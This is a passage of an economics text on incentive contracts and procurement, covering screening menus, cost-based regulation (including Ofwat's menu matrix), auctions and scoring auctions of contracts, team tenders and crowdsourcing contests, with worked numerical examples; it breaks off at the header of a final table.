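Now let t lie anywhere from 1 to 2, with every value equally likely. Let U(t) be the profit of an agent with cost parameter t, and e(t) the effort the buyer asks of him. He could always take the contract meant for someone very slightly less able and do the same work a little more cheaply. Since cost is te²/2, he would save e²/2 for each unit of difference in t. His profit must therefore grow at that rate as t falls:

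U(t) = ∫ from t to 2 of e(s)²/2 ds

This is the envelope formula. An honest agent has already chosen his best report, so a tiny change in the report makes no difference to his profit, and t affects his profit only through its direct effect on his cost. Each agent's rent depends on the effort the buyer asks of all less able agents.

Let F(t) be the share of agents with a cost parameter below t, and f(t) the density of agents at t. If the buyer asks for more effort at t, she gets it from the f(t) agents there, and she has to pay more rent to all F(t) agents who are abler. Averaging over all types, she therefore behaves as if the cost parameter were

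t + F(t)/f(t)

In the example, F(t) = t − 1 and f(t) = 1, so the virtual cost parameter is 2t − 1 and she asks for e = 12/(2t − 1).

| Cost parameter t | Efficient effort | Effort asked | Agent's rent | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | $24 | $96 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 6 | $6 | $33 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | $0 | $16 |

The most able agent now collects $24 instead of $8, because he can imitate agents of medium ability, who do more than 4 units. The buyer makes about $39.60 on average. She would make $36 if she required efficient effort, and about $49.90 if she knew each agent's ability.

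The formula works as long as F(t)/f(t) rises with t, which Laffont and Martimort say is true of most common distributions with a single peak. Otherwise it may assign more effort to a less able agent than to an abler one, which no truthful menu can do. The buyer then has to give a band of neighbouring types the same contract, which is called bunching. When effort falls as t rises, single crossing guarantees that if no agent gains by slightly misstating his type, none gains by misstating it a lot, so the buyer needs to rule out only small lies.

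### When the buyer sees only the final cost

A government buying a missile can audit the firm's costs but cannot measure its managers' effort. Laffont and Tirole (1986) built the standard model of this case in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*. In the model, described earlier, a firm's final cost is C = β − e, where e is its managers' effort. The efficiency parameter β is the firm's innate cost, or what the job would cost without any effort to economise.

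The problem reduces to one of hidden ability alone, even though the buyer can't observe effort either. The buyer asks the firm to report its innate cost β, assigns it a cost target C, and penalizes it for missing the target. To meet the target, the firm must exert effort β − C, so it has no freedom in choosing its effort. Laffont and Martimort call this "false moral hazard". A firm that lies about β must also change its effort to hit the target set for the cost it reported, so the usual truthfulness condition already covers lying and changing effort together.

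Garrett (2021), in *Payoff implications of incentive contracting*, sets out the version in which the buyer wants a single unit, reimburses its final cost and adds a fee. Let ψ(e) be the burden of effort to the managers, in dollars. A firm with a slightly lower innate cost can hit the same target with slightly less effort, which saves it ψ′(e), the burden of the last unit. Its rent is therefore the sum of ψ′(e) over all the less efficient firms. The same reasoning about rents as before then has the buyer choose each firm's effort to maximise

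e − ψ(e) − (F(β)/f(β)) ψ′(e)

which is the saving, less the managers' burden, less the extra rent for more efficient firms. At the best effort,

ψ′(e) = 1 − (F(β)/f(β)) ψ″(e)

An efficient rule would set ψ′(e) = 1, so that saving the last dollar causes the managers disutility worth one dollar. This rule applies only to the firm with the lowest innate cost, because F(β) is zero for that firm.

If the burden of effort is e²/20, as in the earlier ratchet effect example, and innate cost β is uniformly distributed between 90 and 100, the condition becomes e/10 = 1 − (β − 90)/10, so e = 100 − β.

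| Innate cost | Effort | Final cost | Fee | Firm's profit after its managers' burden | Total the buyer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 5 | 90 |
| 95 | 5 | 90 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 92.50 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The buyer pays 93.33 on average. If she reimbursed costs, no firm would make an effort and she would pay 95 on average. A single fixed price would also have to be 95, since the least efficient firm needs that much to cover a final cost of 90 and a burden of 5. If she could see innate costs, she would pay 90.

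The incentives therefore save the buyer 1.67 compared with reimbursement, and the firms' average profit is also 1.67. Garrett proves that when innate costs are uniformly distributed, a buyer who knows the burden of effort and designs the best contract gets at least half of the total gain, whatever that burden is. He was responding to a complaint that followed Britain's privatisations of the 1980s, when the public saw utilities making large profits under incentive regulation and little benefit to itself, and the Blair government later imposed a windfall tax. Under Garrett's assumptions, large rents are a sign that the buyer has gained too, because her guaranteed gain rises with them. Her guaranteed share tends to be more than half when more firms have low innate costs and a few have high ones, a pattern he finds common in empirical work.

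### Replacing the fee schedule with straight lines

Paying each firm only if it hits an exact target is a brittle arrangement, since a small accounting error would trigger the penalty. The buyer can publish a fee for every final cost instead. In the example, the fee for a final cost C between 80 and 100 is

(100 − C)²/40

A firm that picks its own cost from this schedule will choose the one the buyer intended for it. The schedule is convex, meaning it bends upward. Near a cost of 80, the fee rises by about a dollar for each dollar saved, and near a cost of 100 it rises by almost nothing.

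She can also replace the curve with its tangent lines. Each line is a contract with a cost target, a fee for hitting it, and the share of any overrun or saving that the firm bears or keeps. This share is called the power of the contract.

| Cost target | Fee at the target | Firm's share of any saving or overrun |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 100% |
| 90 | 2.50 | 50% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% |

The top line is a fixed-price contract, in which the buyer pays 90 whatever the job costs. On the bottom line, she reimburses the cost and pays nothing else. The lines between these two cover every target from 80 to 100.

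Replacing the curve with its tangents changes nothing because a convex curve lies on or above each of them. For any final cost the firm plans, its best line is therefore the one that touches the curve at that cost, and this line pays what the curve would have paid. A firm that chooses a line and then an effort has the same opportunities as a firm facing the curve. If the curve were concave, its tangents would lie above it, and a firm could collect more than the buyer meant to pay. Laffont and Martimort show that when the buyer pays for output, the curve is convex if each unit is worth the same to her and F(t)/(t f(t)) rises with t. The earlier example with $12 units meets both conditions, and its lines are piece rates with an entry fee. An agent with t = 1 pays $48 to receive $12 a unit, one with t = 1.5 pays $21 to receive $9, and one with t = 2 pays $16 to receive $8.

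Straight lines also work better if the buyer measures cost with error. Laffont and Martimort point out that an error that averages zero doesn't change the average payment on a straight line, so firms make the same choices. On the curve, an error of plus or minus 4 would raise the average fee by 0.40.

A buyer needs only a few lines. According to *Simple menus of cost‐based contracts with monotone optimal effort*, William Rogerson showed in 2003 that a menu with two entries, a fixed price and cost reimbursement, captures at least three-quarters of the surplus from the best contract when innate costs are uniformly distributed. In the example, the buyer offers a fixed price of 90 or reimbursement. A firm with an innate cost below 95 takes the fixed price, and the others choose reimbursement and make no effort. She pays 93.75 on average, saving 1.25, which is exactly three-quarters of the best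 possible 1.67. Adding the 50% line lowers her average payment to 93.44 and achieves 94% of the best possible saving. Two entries do better when she is less uncertain. If innate costs ran only from 90 to 95, every firm would accept the fixed price of 90, and that single contract would achieve about 86% of the best possible saving.

### A regulator's matrix

British regulators have used menus like this. *Menu regulation* (2008), by the economics consultancy Oxera, explains the menu that Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, proposed for its next review of water charges. The business plan each company submits for its spending determines its contract. The baseline, set at 100, is Ofwat's own estimate of what the company needs to spend.

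| | Plan 90 | Plan 95 | Plan 100 | Plan 105 | Plan 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's share of savings or overruns | 35% | 32.5% | 30% | 27.5% | 25% |
| Allowed spending | 97.5 | 98.75 | 100 | 101.25 | 102.5 |
| Extra income | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0 | −0.41 | −0.88 |
| Reward if it spends 90 | 3.25 | 3.19 | 3.00 | 2.69 | 2.25 |
| Reward if it spends 95 | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.50 | 1.31 | 1.00 |
| Reward if it spends 100 | −0.25 | −0.06 | 0.00 | −0.06 | −0.25 |
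| Reward if it spends 105 | −2.00 | −1.69 | −1.50 | −1.44 | −1.50 |
| Reward if it spends 110 | −3.75 | −3.31 | −3.00 | −2.81 | −2.75 |

The reward is the company's share times the gap between allowed and actual spending, plus the extra income. A company that plans 95 and spends 95 gets 32.5% of 3.75, plus 0.34, which is 1.56. If it had planned 105 and spent 95, it would have got 1.31. In each of the five reward rows, the reward is largest where the plan equals actual spending. Down each column, the reward falls as spending rises, so the company also gains by spending less.

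The extra income is what makes the honest plan best, and it can be derived from the other two rows. Let x be the plan minus 100 and z the actual spending minus 100. The company's share is 0.30 − 0.005x, and its allowed spending is 100 + 0.25x, which gives the company's plan a weight of one quarter and the baseline a weight of three quarters. If I(x) is the extra income, the reward is

(0.25x − z)(0.30 − 0.005x) + I(x)

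For the honest plan to be best, a small change in x must make no difference to the reward when x = z. Differentiating with respect to x and then setting z = x gives

0.075 + 0.0025x + I′(x) = 0

so, with no extra income for a plan of 100,

I(x) = −0.075x − 0.00125x²

This gives 0.625 for a plan of 90 and −0.875 for a plan of 110, which match the printed figures after rounding. Putting I(x) back into the reward and rearranging gives

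−0.30z + 0.0025z² − 0.0025(x − z)²

The last term is the whole penalty for an inaccurate plan. The other two terms depend only on what the company spends and form a convex curve in z. Each column of the matrix is a tangent to that curve, so Ofwat's menu has the same structure as Laffont and Tirole's.

This also explains why the matrix still works when the company can choose its effort. Whatever spending the company aims for, its best plan is that same amount, so it can decide how hard to economise and then submit the spending it expects. It doesn't have to be certain of the outcome, because the reward in each column falls linearly with spending, so only average spending matters.

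However, the plan does not reveal the lowest cost at which the company could operate. With a 30% share, its managers stop economising when saving another £1 would take effort they value at 30p, and the honest plan includes whatever waste remains at that point. The penalty for inaccuracy is also small. With a baseline of £1 billion, a company that overstates its plan by £50 million loses £625,000. Overstating it by £100 million costs four times as much, £2.5 million, which is 0.25% of the baseline.

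So a modest side benefit from a high plan can outweigh the penalty, such as when the plan influences the baseline. Suppose the regulator shifts the whole matrix upward by a tenth of the amount by which the plan exceeds 100. A company that expects to spend 100 gets no reward if it submits an honest plan. If it submits a plan of 106, the baseline becomes 100.6, so the company appears to have spent less than it needed and its reward rises to about 0.09. The gain grows in proportion to the overstatement, while the penalty grows with its square, so a small enough overstatement always raises the company's reward.

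Ofwat considered this kind of baseline. It proposed to start from past spending for maintaining existing assets and from companies' first business plans for enhancements, subject to comparison between companies and other checks. Oxera warned that companies might still inflate those first plans. It saw a similar risk in Ofwat's tests of whether a company could raise enough finance. If Ofwat assumed in these tests that a company would spend what it had planned, the company might inflate its plan to win a higher allowance. Ofgem, the energy regulator, used bottom-up engineering models for its baselines, which depend less directly on what companies request.

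### When output is only a noisy sign of effort

In Laffont and Tirole's model, a buyer who knew the firm's innate cost could work out its effort exactly. In other settings, luck often affects the result too, so knowing an agent's ability isn't enough to work out his effort. For example, a salesman may work hard and sell nothing. His employer then has to pay him according to results he only partly controls, and if he dislikes risk, she must compensate him for bearing it.

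Castro-Pires, Chade and Swinkels (2024), in *Disentangling Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection*, ask when a buyer can solve the problems of hidden effort and hidden ability one after the other. They call this decoupling. Chade and Swinkels (2021) set out the procedure in an earlier version of the paper:

1. For each type, each level of effort and each level of profit for the agent, find the cheapest pay scheme under which he would not want to change his effort slightly.
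2. Treat the cost of those schemes as the cost of effort, and choose an effort and a profit for each ability level, as in the examples above.
3. Give each type the pay scheme from step 1 that matches the effort and profit chosen for him in step 2.

This procedure ignores double deviations, so the buyer has to check for them afterwards. It is enough to check that the last unit of effort she asks for costs an abler agent more than it costs a less able one. The $12-a-unit example with t between 1 and 2 passes this test, because at the efforts the buyer chooses, the last unit costs the ablest agent $12, the middle one $9 and the least able $8.

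The reason is clearest when the chance of each result changes in proportion to effort. Each contract then amounts to a rate of pay per unit of effort plus a fixed sum. An abler agent supplies more effort at any rate, so a higher rate is worth more to him. No menu can therefore lead him to choose a lower rate than a less able agent does. In this case the test is necessary as well as sufficient, and Chade and Swinkels suggest building it into step 2. If the unconstrained solution fails the test over some range of ability, the buyer gives everyone in that range the same marginal incentive, though their pay schemes can still differ. In other cases the test is only sufficient. Chade and Swinkels also prove that decoupling works whenever the agent's alternatives to the job are good enough.

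When decoupling is valid, the standard results from studying hidden ability and hidden effort separately still hold. Every agent but the least able earns a rent, and under mild conditions both problems push effort below the efficient level. But in insurance, where customers know their own risk and also choose how careful to be, the two effects can work against each other.

### When one contract is enough

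These menus often charge the agent a fee. In the piece-rate example, the ablest agent pays $48 before he earns anything. If the agent has no money, the buyer can only offer contracts that never leave him owing her, a restriction economists call limited liability. Limited liability can remove the advantage of offering a menu.

Gottlieb and Moreira (2022), in *Simple contracts with adverse selection and moral hazard*, prove that offering every agent the same contract is optimal if the agents are risk-neutral and have limited liability, and if the distribution of output satisfies a condition called multiplicative separability. This condition always holds when the work can only succeed or fail.

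Suppose a success is worth $100 to the buyer, and she offers two contracts. One pays $40 for a success. The other pays $10 for a success and $20 regardless. If she withdraws the second, an agent who had chosen it moves to the first, where he expects to be no better off. He works at least as hard because more of his pay depends on success. Each additional expected success takes at most $40 worth of effort and is worth $100 to the buyer, so their combined gain does not fall. Since the agent is no better off, the buyer is at least as well off as before. The same reasoning applies to any menu of contracts, as long as the largest reward for success is no more than success is worth to her. It breaks down if the contract with the larger reward carries a fee, because a less able agent might then refuse the job when his own contract is withdrawn.

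Gottlieb and Moreira describe the single contract more fully for cases with more than two possible outputs. If higher output is a reliable sign of better work and the buyer's payoff never falls as output rises, the best contract is a debt, meaning the agent owes her a fixed sum out of what he produces and keeps the rest. Their results hold approximately when the separability condition nearly holds.

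Siwen Liu's *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection* keeps limited liability and lets an agent of one of two ability types choose any probability distribution over outputs. Since the buyer cannot charge fees, she can distinguish between contracts in two ways, by their power and by their range. Power here means how steeply pay rises with the effort an output requires, and range is the set of outputs on which a contract pays the full reward. If both contracts have the same power, she can widen both ranges until the contracts are identical, so one contract is enough. If their powers differ, she has to leave some high outputs out of the less able agent's range or some low outputs out of the abler agent's range.

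For example, she can stop rewarding the less able agent for output above a certain level, which makes his contract less attractive to an abler agent who planned to produce more. In the best menu, the abler agent's contract has equal or lower power than the less able agent's. This reverses Laffont and Tirole's result, in which the efficient firm could keep a larger share of its savings because it accepted a lower cost target in return. Liu also shows that, if effort rises more and more steeply with output, a single contract is optimal exactly when a buyer who could see ability but not effort would give the less able agent a contract with equal or lower power than the abler agent's.

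Guruganesh, Schneider, Wang and Zhao showed in 2023 that the best menu can earn the buyer more than the best single contract by a factor that grows with the number of actions open to the agent. Their examples need at least three possible outputs, because one contract is enough when the work can only succeed or fail. Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang showed in 2021 that computing either the best single contract or the best menu is APX-hard, which means that no known fast method can guarantee a result arbitrarily close to the best. The linear program of Gan and colleagues avoids this difficulty because it lets the buyer draw the terms of a contract at random after she hears the agent's report.

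## Choosing among several bidders

When several agents want the same job, competition lets the buyer leave the winner less rent than she would have to leave a single agent. But the winner still has to work well after the bidding, and the terms that motivate it also affect how it bids. A fixed price gives the winner a full incentive to cut costs, but also lets it keep its whole cost advantage over the next bidder. If the buyer shares the winner's costs, she takes back some of that advantage but weakens the winner's incentive to save.

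### One cost share for every bidder

*Bidding for Contracts* (McAfee and McMillan, 1986) analyses this trade-off for a government that takes sealed bids from contractors who may dislike risk. The contract is linear, so the winner bears a fixed share of its final cost, and that share is the same whichever firm wins.

Suppose two of the earlier firms each name a fee. Each firm's innate cost is equally likely to lie anywhere from 90 to 100, and its managers bear a burden of e²/20 for an effort of e. The buyer hires the firm with the lower fee, pays it the other firm's fee, and reimburses part of its final cost. A firm that bears a share s of its cost chooses an effort of 10s.

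| Share of cost the winner bears | Winner's effort | Winner's average profit | Buyer's average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 3.33 | 91.67 |
| 67% | 6.67 | 2.22 | 91.11 |
| 50% | 5 | 1.67 | 91.25 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 0.83 | 91.98 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 95.00 |

The two firms' innate costs are 3.33 apart on average. If the winner bears its whole cost, the fees differ by the same amount and the winner keeps the difference. If it bears half, the fees differ by only half as much, so the winner's profit is smaller. In the last row of the table, the buyer reimburses the whole cost, so firms no longer care about their innate costs. Both ask for a fee of zero, and the buyer has to choose between them at random.

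The best share in this example is one minus a tenth of the average gap between the two lowest innate costs. With five bidders, the average gap is 1.67 and the best share is 83%. If the firms' innate costs were identical, the buyer would set a fixed price. Risk also lowers the best share. Suppose final costs depend partly on luck, and each firm wants an extra s² for bearing a share s of that risk. With two bidders, the best share then falls from 67% to 56%. McAfee and McMillan show more generally that the best linear contract is never pure reimbursement, may be a fixed price, and usually lies between the two.

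Sharing costs also makes it harder to pick the lowest-cost firm, a trade-off that Samuelson (1986) modelled. If the winner bears only 25% of its cost, a firm that is cheaper by 4 can undercut its rival's fee by only 1. The costlier firm could then win because of a small difference in how much the two firms dislike risk.

### The best contract for the winner

The buyer can do better if each firm's share depends on its own bid, as it does in a menu for a single firm. *Auctioning Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1985) finds the best arrangement for firms that privately know their future costs and choose their effort after winning.

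Let x(β) be the chance that a firm with innate cost β wins. If the buyer asks firms at β for slightly more effort, she gains only when one of them wins, so her expected gain is proportional to x(β). She must also leave more rent to abler firms, which could imitate a firm at β. They would profit from imitating it only if they won the job, so the expected extra rent is proportional to x(β) too. The chance of winning therefore cancels out, and she asks for the same effort as if she faced one firm, which is 100 − β in the example. A firm with a lower innate cost is cheaper for her even after she counts the rent, so she hires the ablest firm.

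Competition reduces the winner's rent. With one firm, the rent is the sum of ψ′(e) over every less able type, up to 100. With several, a firm that exaggerates its cost beyond the runner-up's loses the job, so the sum stops at the runner-up's type. The winner therefore gets the contract it would face alone if the range of types ended at the runner-up's. Shortening the range doesn't change the effort asked of the remaining types, because that effort depends on the ratio F(β)/f(β), and doing so divides F and f by the same number. The table shows a winner whose innate cost is 92.

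| Runner-up's innate cost | Winner's effort | Final cost | Fee | Winner's profit | Buyer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, or no rival | 8 | 84 | 6.40 | 3.20 | 90.40 |
| 96 | 8 | 84 | 5.60 | 2.40 | 89.60 |
| 94 | 8 | 84 | 4.60 | 1.40 | 88.60 |

The buyer can reach this result by holding a second-price auction for the right to choose from the single-firm menu. The menu is worth (100 − β)²/20 to a firm with innate cost β, so it is worth 3.20 to a firm at 92 and 0.80 to a firm at 96. The firm at 92 wins, pays 0.80 and keeps 2.40. Because the rival's bid sets the price of the menu, the winner has no reason to bid falsely or to pick the wrong line. Laffont and Tirole likewise show that truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in an auction that uses the two best bids. In their auction, the winner's fixed payment rises with the second-lowest cost announced, and its share of any overrun falls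 as its own announced cost rises.

The averages depend on the number of bidders as follows:

| Bidders | Winner's innate cost | Winner's effort | Winner's profit | Buyer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.00 | 5.00 | 1.67 | 93.33 |
| 2 | 93.33 | 6.67 | 1.67 | 90.83 |
| 5 | 91.67 | 8.33 | 1.19 | 88.10 |
| 10 | 90.91 | 9.09 | 0.76 | 86.74 |

Adding a second bidder leaves the winner's average profit at 1.67. The rival reduces what a given winner earns, but the winner tends to be more able, and more able firms earn more. In its 2014 account of Tirole's work, the Nobel Prize committee argues that auctions should lead to higher-powered contracts, in which the firm bears more of its own costs, because they reduce the buyer's uncertainty. In this example, each firm's share of its costs stays the same however many firms bid, but the winner's average share rises from 50% with one bidder to 67% with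 two and 83% with five.

McAfee and McMillan (1987) found much the same pattern in *Competition for Agency Contracts* for agents who produce output. An abler agent keeps a larger share of what he adds and works closer to the efficient rate, and the best contract is often linear. Branco showed in *Auctioning incentive contracts* that the main features also hold when the firms face a common cost that none of them knows when bidding.

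### When more bidders cost the buyer money

In these models, a less able firm never wants to pose as an abler one. Chakraborty, Khalil and Lawarree (2020) point out in *Competitive Procurement with Ex Post Moral Hazard* that this is because the buyer can work out a firm's effort once she knows its type and can make the firm bear any loss. When they drop both assumptions, a firm may gain by bidding low, winning and then cutting back on effort.

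Suppose a job always succeeds if the winning firm works and succeeds half the time if the firm shirks. Working costs an able firm 4 and a less able firm 6, while shirking costs them 0 and 1 respectively. Each firm is equally likely to be either type. The buyer can't fine anyone, wants whichever firm wins to work, and must hire an able firm if one has bid.

An able winner must be paid 8 for a success to get it to work, since working raises its chance of success by one half. A less able firm that claims to be able and then shirks expects a profit of 8/2 − 1 = 3 if it wins. With three bidders, it wins seven times as often by lying as by being honest. To be willing to bid honestly, it must therefore earn a profit of 7 × 3 = 21 when it wins honestly, which requires a payment of 27.

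| Bidders | Payment to an able winner | Payment to a less able winner | Buyer's average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 8 | 15 | 9.75 |
| 3 | 8 | 27 | 10.38 |
| 4 | 8 | 51 | 10.69 |

The buyer does best with two bidders. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that she may want to limit the number of firms. If she can't, she can get the same result by sometimes giving the job to a less able firm even when a more able one has bid, which gives less able firms more reason to be honest. If she does this, extra bidders neither help nor hurt her. Chakraborty and colleagues also note that the European Commission recommends inviting only some potential suppliers where competition is strong.

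### Bidding on price and quality together

So far the bidders have competed on cost alone. In a scoring auction, each one offers a price together with a promised quality or completion time, and the buyer ranks the offers by a formula she has announced. The winner delivers its own offer in a first-score auction, but has to match only the second-best score in a second-score auction. Che (1993), in *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions*, found that the buyer does best with a formula that gives quality less credit than it is worth to her.

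The earlier agents can illustrate this if e now stands for promised quality that the buyer can check. As before, e units cost an agent te²/2 and are worth $12 each to the buyer. Suppose two firms, with t = 1.5 and t = 2, compete in a second-score auction. The buyer can score bids by their full value, 12e minus the price, or use a lower score, 6e + e²/4 minus the price. Under the lower score, a firm offering 4 units gets $8 of credit for another unit, and this credit rises to the full $12 at 12 units.

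| | Full credit for quality | Reduced credit |
|---|---|---|
| Quality the winner offers | 8 | 6 |
| Best score the runner-up can afford | 36 | 12 |
| Price | $60 | $33 |
| Winner's profit | $12 | $6 |
| Buyer's gain | $36 | $39 |

A firm adds quality until another unit would raise its cost by more than its score, so the formula fixes the quality and the firms compete on price. Under the reduced credit, the winner supplies 6 units, the same as that type would under the best single-agent menu. Like the menu, the reduced credit shrinks the abler firm's advantage over the runner-up. The buyer gains on average but not every time. If both firms had t = 1.5, she would make $45 under the reduced formula and $48 under the full one, because there would be no rent to reduce.

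As with the menu, she has to keep to her terms afterwards, even though she would gain by buying more quality from the winner. Che shows that if she can't commit, the only formula she can credibly use is her own valuation. Quality is then efficient, but higher than she would choose after accounting for the winner's rent.

In *Properties of scoring auctions*, Asker and Cantillon (2008) let suppliers differ in several ways at once and prove that scoring auctions do better than several common alternatives, including price-only auctions with a minimum quality and "beauty contests". If the firms' costs are related, one auction may not be enough, because the buyer can learn about the winner's costs from the losing bids. In the case studied in *The design of multidimensional auctions* (1997), the buyer should first choose a firm and then bargain with it over quality.

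Highway departments use scoring auctions to shorten roadworks. Under Caltrans' *Project Delivery Directive Number PD-01*, contractors in California bid both a cost and a number of days, and the department adds the money value of the time to the cost. Suppose each day costs road users $20,000. A bid of $10.4 million and 70 days scores $11.8 million and beats a bid of $10 million and 100 days, which scores $12 million.

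In *Procurement Contracting With Time Incentives*, Lewis and Bajari (2011) compared contracts of this kind with otherwise similar standard ones that California awarded between 2003 and 2008. They report that the scored contracts finished 30–40% faster, and that the gain to commuters exceeded the increase in what the state paid. The state did not assign the method at random, so the reliability of the comparison depends on how similar the two groups of contracts were.

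A contractor can profit by promising to finish sooner than it can if the daily late penalty is lower than the value the score puts on a day. Suppose the score counts a day at $20,000 but the contractor pays only $12,000 for each day it is late. A firm that needs 80 days can promise 70, raise its price by $200,000 without hurting its score, pay $120,000 in penalties and gain $80,000. If the two rates are equal, it gains nothing by misstating the time. *Contractors' and agency decisions and policy implications in A+B bidding (2015)* therefore recommends equal rates for the score, the late penalty and the early bonus, with no cap on the bonus. In practice, agencies often cap the bonus and set it below the penalty. The paper also finds that an agency may be justified in valuing a day at less than its true cost to traffic, which resembles Che's advice about quality.

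Some contract terms are better fixed in advance than left to bidding. In some auctions of Louisiana oil leases, companies bid both cash and a royalty, which is a share of the oil revenue. A company that wins by promising a high royalty keeps less of the revenue and has less reason to drill. Kong, Perrigne and Vuong (2022), in *Multidimensional Auctions of Contracts*, estimate that the state earned less this way than it would have from cash bids with a fixed royalty, and that development was no better. More generally, according to *Security Bid Auctions for Agency Contracts*, bids in shares or options narrow the gap between the top two bidders, so the seller collects more, but they also reduce the winner's effort.

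### Offers that cover every outcome

A bid can also be a complete contract that specifies what the agent will be paid after any messages and any result. Csóka's *Efficient Teamwork* builds a tender from such bids for projects in which each agent privately knows his options, his costs and the odds of each result. The buyer promises to accept the offers and later send the messages that maximize her worst-case payoff.

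Suppose early completion is worth $10 more to the principal than late completion, and an agent is equally likely to finish early or late. If he asks for $20 and says only that he may finish early, she treats his offer as late completion for $20, because she judges offers by their worst case. If he instead asks for $25 when early and $15 when late, he still expects $20, but her payoff is now the same as from late completion for $15, whether he finishes early or late. His offer therefore beats a rival's promise to finish late for $19.99. He can make the same offer without knowing what early completion is worth to her by letting her choose an amount x and asking for $20 + 0.5x if early and $20 − 0.5x if late. She will choose x = $10.

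Exaggerating doesn't help him. If he claims a 60% chance of finishing early and adjusts the payments to match, he gets $24 if early and $14 if late. His offer looks $1 better to the buyer, but he also expects to be paid $1 less, so he could just as well have cut his price by $1.

*From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (Csóka, 2026) defines a truthful offer as one under which the agent has an honest strategy that guarantees him at least a stated expected profit, whatever the buyer and the other agents do. In effect, the agent describes how he can work and accepts any plan that preserves this guarantee.

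Such offers help the buyer choose a team. In one of Csóka's examples, a project is worth 20 if two tasks both succeed and nothing otherwise. Agent A can do the first task for 5. Agent B needs 6 but can wait and cancel at no cost. The second task succeeds half the time. Agent C spends 1 to find out and 2 more if it succeeds, but learns the result late. Agent D spends 1 more than C in either case and learns the result early. A and C are the cheaper agents for their tasks, and together they yield an average profit of 3. B and D yield 4 because B needn't start if D fails.

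Suppose each agent asks for a profit of 1. The buyer accepts B and D and sets D's payments so that he bears the risk of his own task. If D succeeds, the buyer pays him 11 and B 7, which leaves her 2 out of 20. If D fails, he pays her 3 and she pays B 1, which again leaves her 2. D's profit is 7 if he succeeds and −5 if he fails, so he must be able to afford the loss. Csóka notes that most real projects involve many smaller risks.

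This also limits what B and D can gain by colluding during the work. If D succeeds but they agree to report a failure, the buyer still gets 2, while their combined profit drops from 8 to −4. More generally, Csóka proves in the 2026 paper that once the buyer has accepted truthful offers, no group can raise its expected total payoff by misreporting while the others are honest, because the others keep their guarantees and the expected total across all parties is already as high as it can be. The exact version of this result assumes risk-neutral agents whose luck is independent of everything the others know.

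The result for the bidding stage is weaker. If each winner is held to his own offer, bidders who secretly coordinate separate offers gain nothing that they couldn't get by entering openly as one consortium. But a consortium that includes all the serious bidders can still raise the price. The tender also doesn't always select the best team, though Csóka reports exact efficiency in two cases, under perfect competition and when agents know one another's abilities. A second-price version, which pays each accepted agent extra for what his offer adds to the buyer's guaranteed payoff, selects efficiently but is highly vulnerable to collusion.

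### Paying experts to stay out

The buyer may already have her team but not know which members have work to do. In *Pay to Quit* (Park and Sohn, 2026), each expert is responsible for one part of a project, such as a software module before release, and privately knows whether it is sound or needs a costly repair. The buyer sees who takes part in the repairs but not who actually works. She can pay bonuses only if the project succeeds, and she can't charge anyone for failure.

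Suppose two experts are each responsible for one part. Each part is sound with probability one half, a repair costs 10, and each unrepaired defect halves the chance of success. If an expert knows that the other part will be sound, a bonus of 20 persuades him to repair a defect in his own, because the repair raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 1. If he expects the other expert to leave a defect, the repair only raises the chance from 0.25 to 0.5, and he needs a bonus of 40. With bonuses of 20 each, both might shirk because each expects the other to.

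Paying only those who take part costs 60. The buyer promises the first expert 40, so that he repairs his part whatever he believes, and then needs to promise the second only 20. Everyone turns up to collect a bonus, including experts whose parts are sound, so the buyer learns nothing from who turns up.

Park and Sohn show that the buyer pays less if she offers a slightly larger bonus for staying out. Experts with sound parts then stay out. So do those who would take part and shirk, because they leave the same defect either way and get more by staying out. Any expert who takes part must therefore be making a repair. When the second expert takes part, the first can count on the second's part being sound and needs a bonus of about 20. The first needs about 40 only when the second stays out, which happens half the time. The average total falls from 60 to 50.

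The saving shrinks as the second expert's part becomes more likely to be sound. If that chance is 90%, the second expert usually stays out, the first expert cannot tell why, and the buyer's total payment rises to 58 even though fewer repairs are needed. The order of the parts also affects the total. If one part has a 90% chance of being sound and the other 10%, the buyer pays 58 when the part more likely to be sound comes second and 42 when it comes first.

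These bonuses work whatever the experts believe about one another. If they all knew the exact odds, the buyer could get the repairs for 40, but a small error in their beliefs could bring back the outcome in which they shirk. The scheme can also be reversed for delicate work such as surgery, where a careless intervention ruins a sound part. Taking part then has a cost even for an expert whose part is sound, so the buyer can pay more for participation and still have him stay out. The others can then infer from his absence that his part is sound.

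## Contests, where the submitted work is the bid

So far, firms have bid first and worked only if they won. In a contest, such as the architectural competition described earlier, everyone does the work first and the losers go unpaid. Clients now post prizes online for the best logo, translation or piece of code. *Crowdsourcing and All-Pay Auctions* (DiPalantino and Vojnovic, 2009) models these online contests as all-pay auctions, in which every bidder pays his bid but only the highest bidder gets the object. The entry serves as the bid, so the agents never report their ability, although the contest has a direct version in which they would report it.

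### How much work each agent submits

Chawla, Hartline and Sivan (2011), in *Optimal Crowdsourcing Contests*, work out a simple case. Suppose a client offers a prize for the best logo. A designer of skill s needs q/s dollars' worth of effort to produce an entry of quality q. He knows his own skill and believes that each rival's skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Let the prize be 1, let there be n designers, and suppose that abler designers submit better entries. A designer who submits q(r), the entry of someone with skill r, wins if all n − 1 rivals have less skill than r, which has probability r^(n−1). If his own skill is s, his expected profit is r^(n−1) − q(r)/s. Multiplying this by s doesn't change which entry suits him best, so he chooses r to maximise

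s·r^(n−1) − q(r)

A bidder who values an object at s and bids q(r) in an all-pay auction would have the same expected profit. In equilibrium, each designer prefers his own entry to anyone else's, so the expression must peak at r = s:

q′(s) = (n − 1)s^(n−1)

A designer with no skill submits nothing, and therefore

q(s) = ((n − 1)/n)·s^n

With two designers and a $1,000 prize, each submits 500s² points. The table shows what a designer with skill 0.8 can expect.

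| Skill whose entry he copies | Quality | Cost to him | Chance of winning | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
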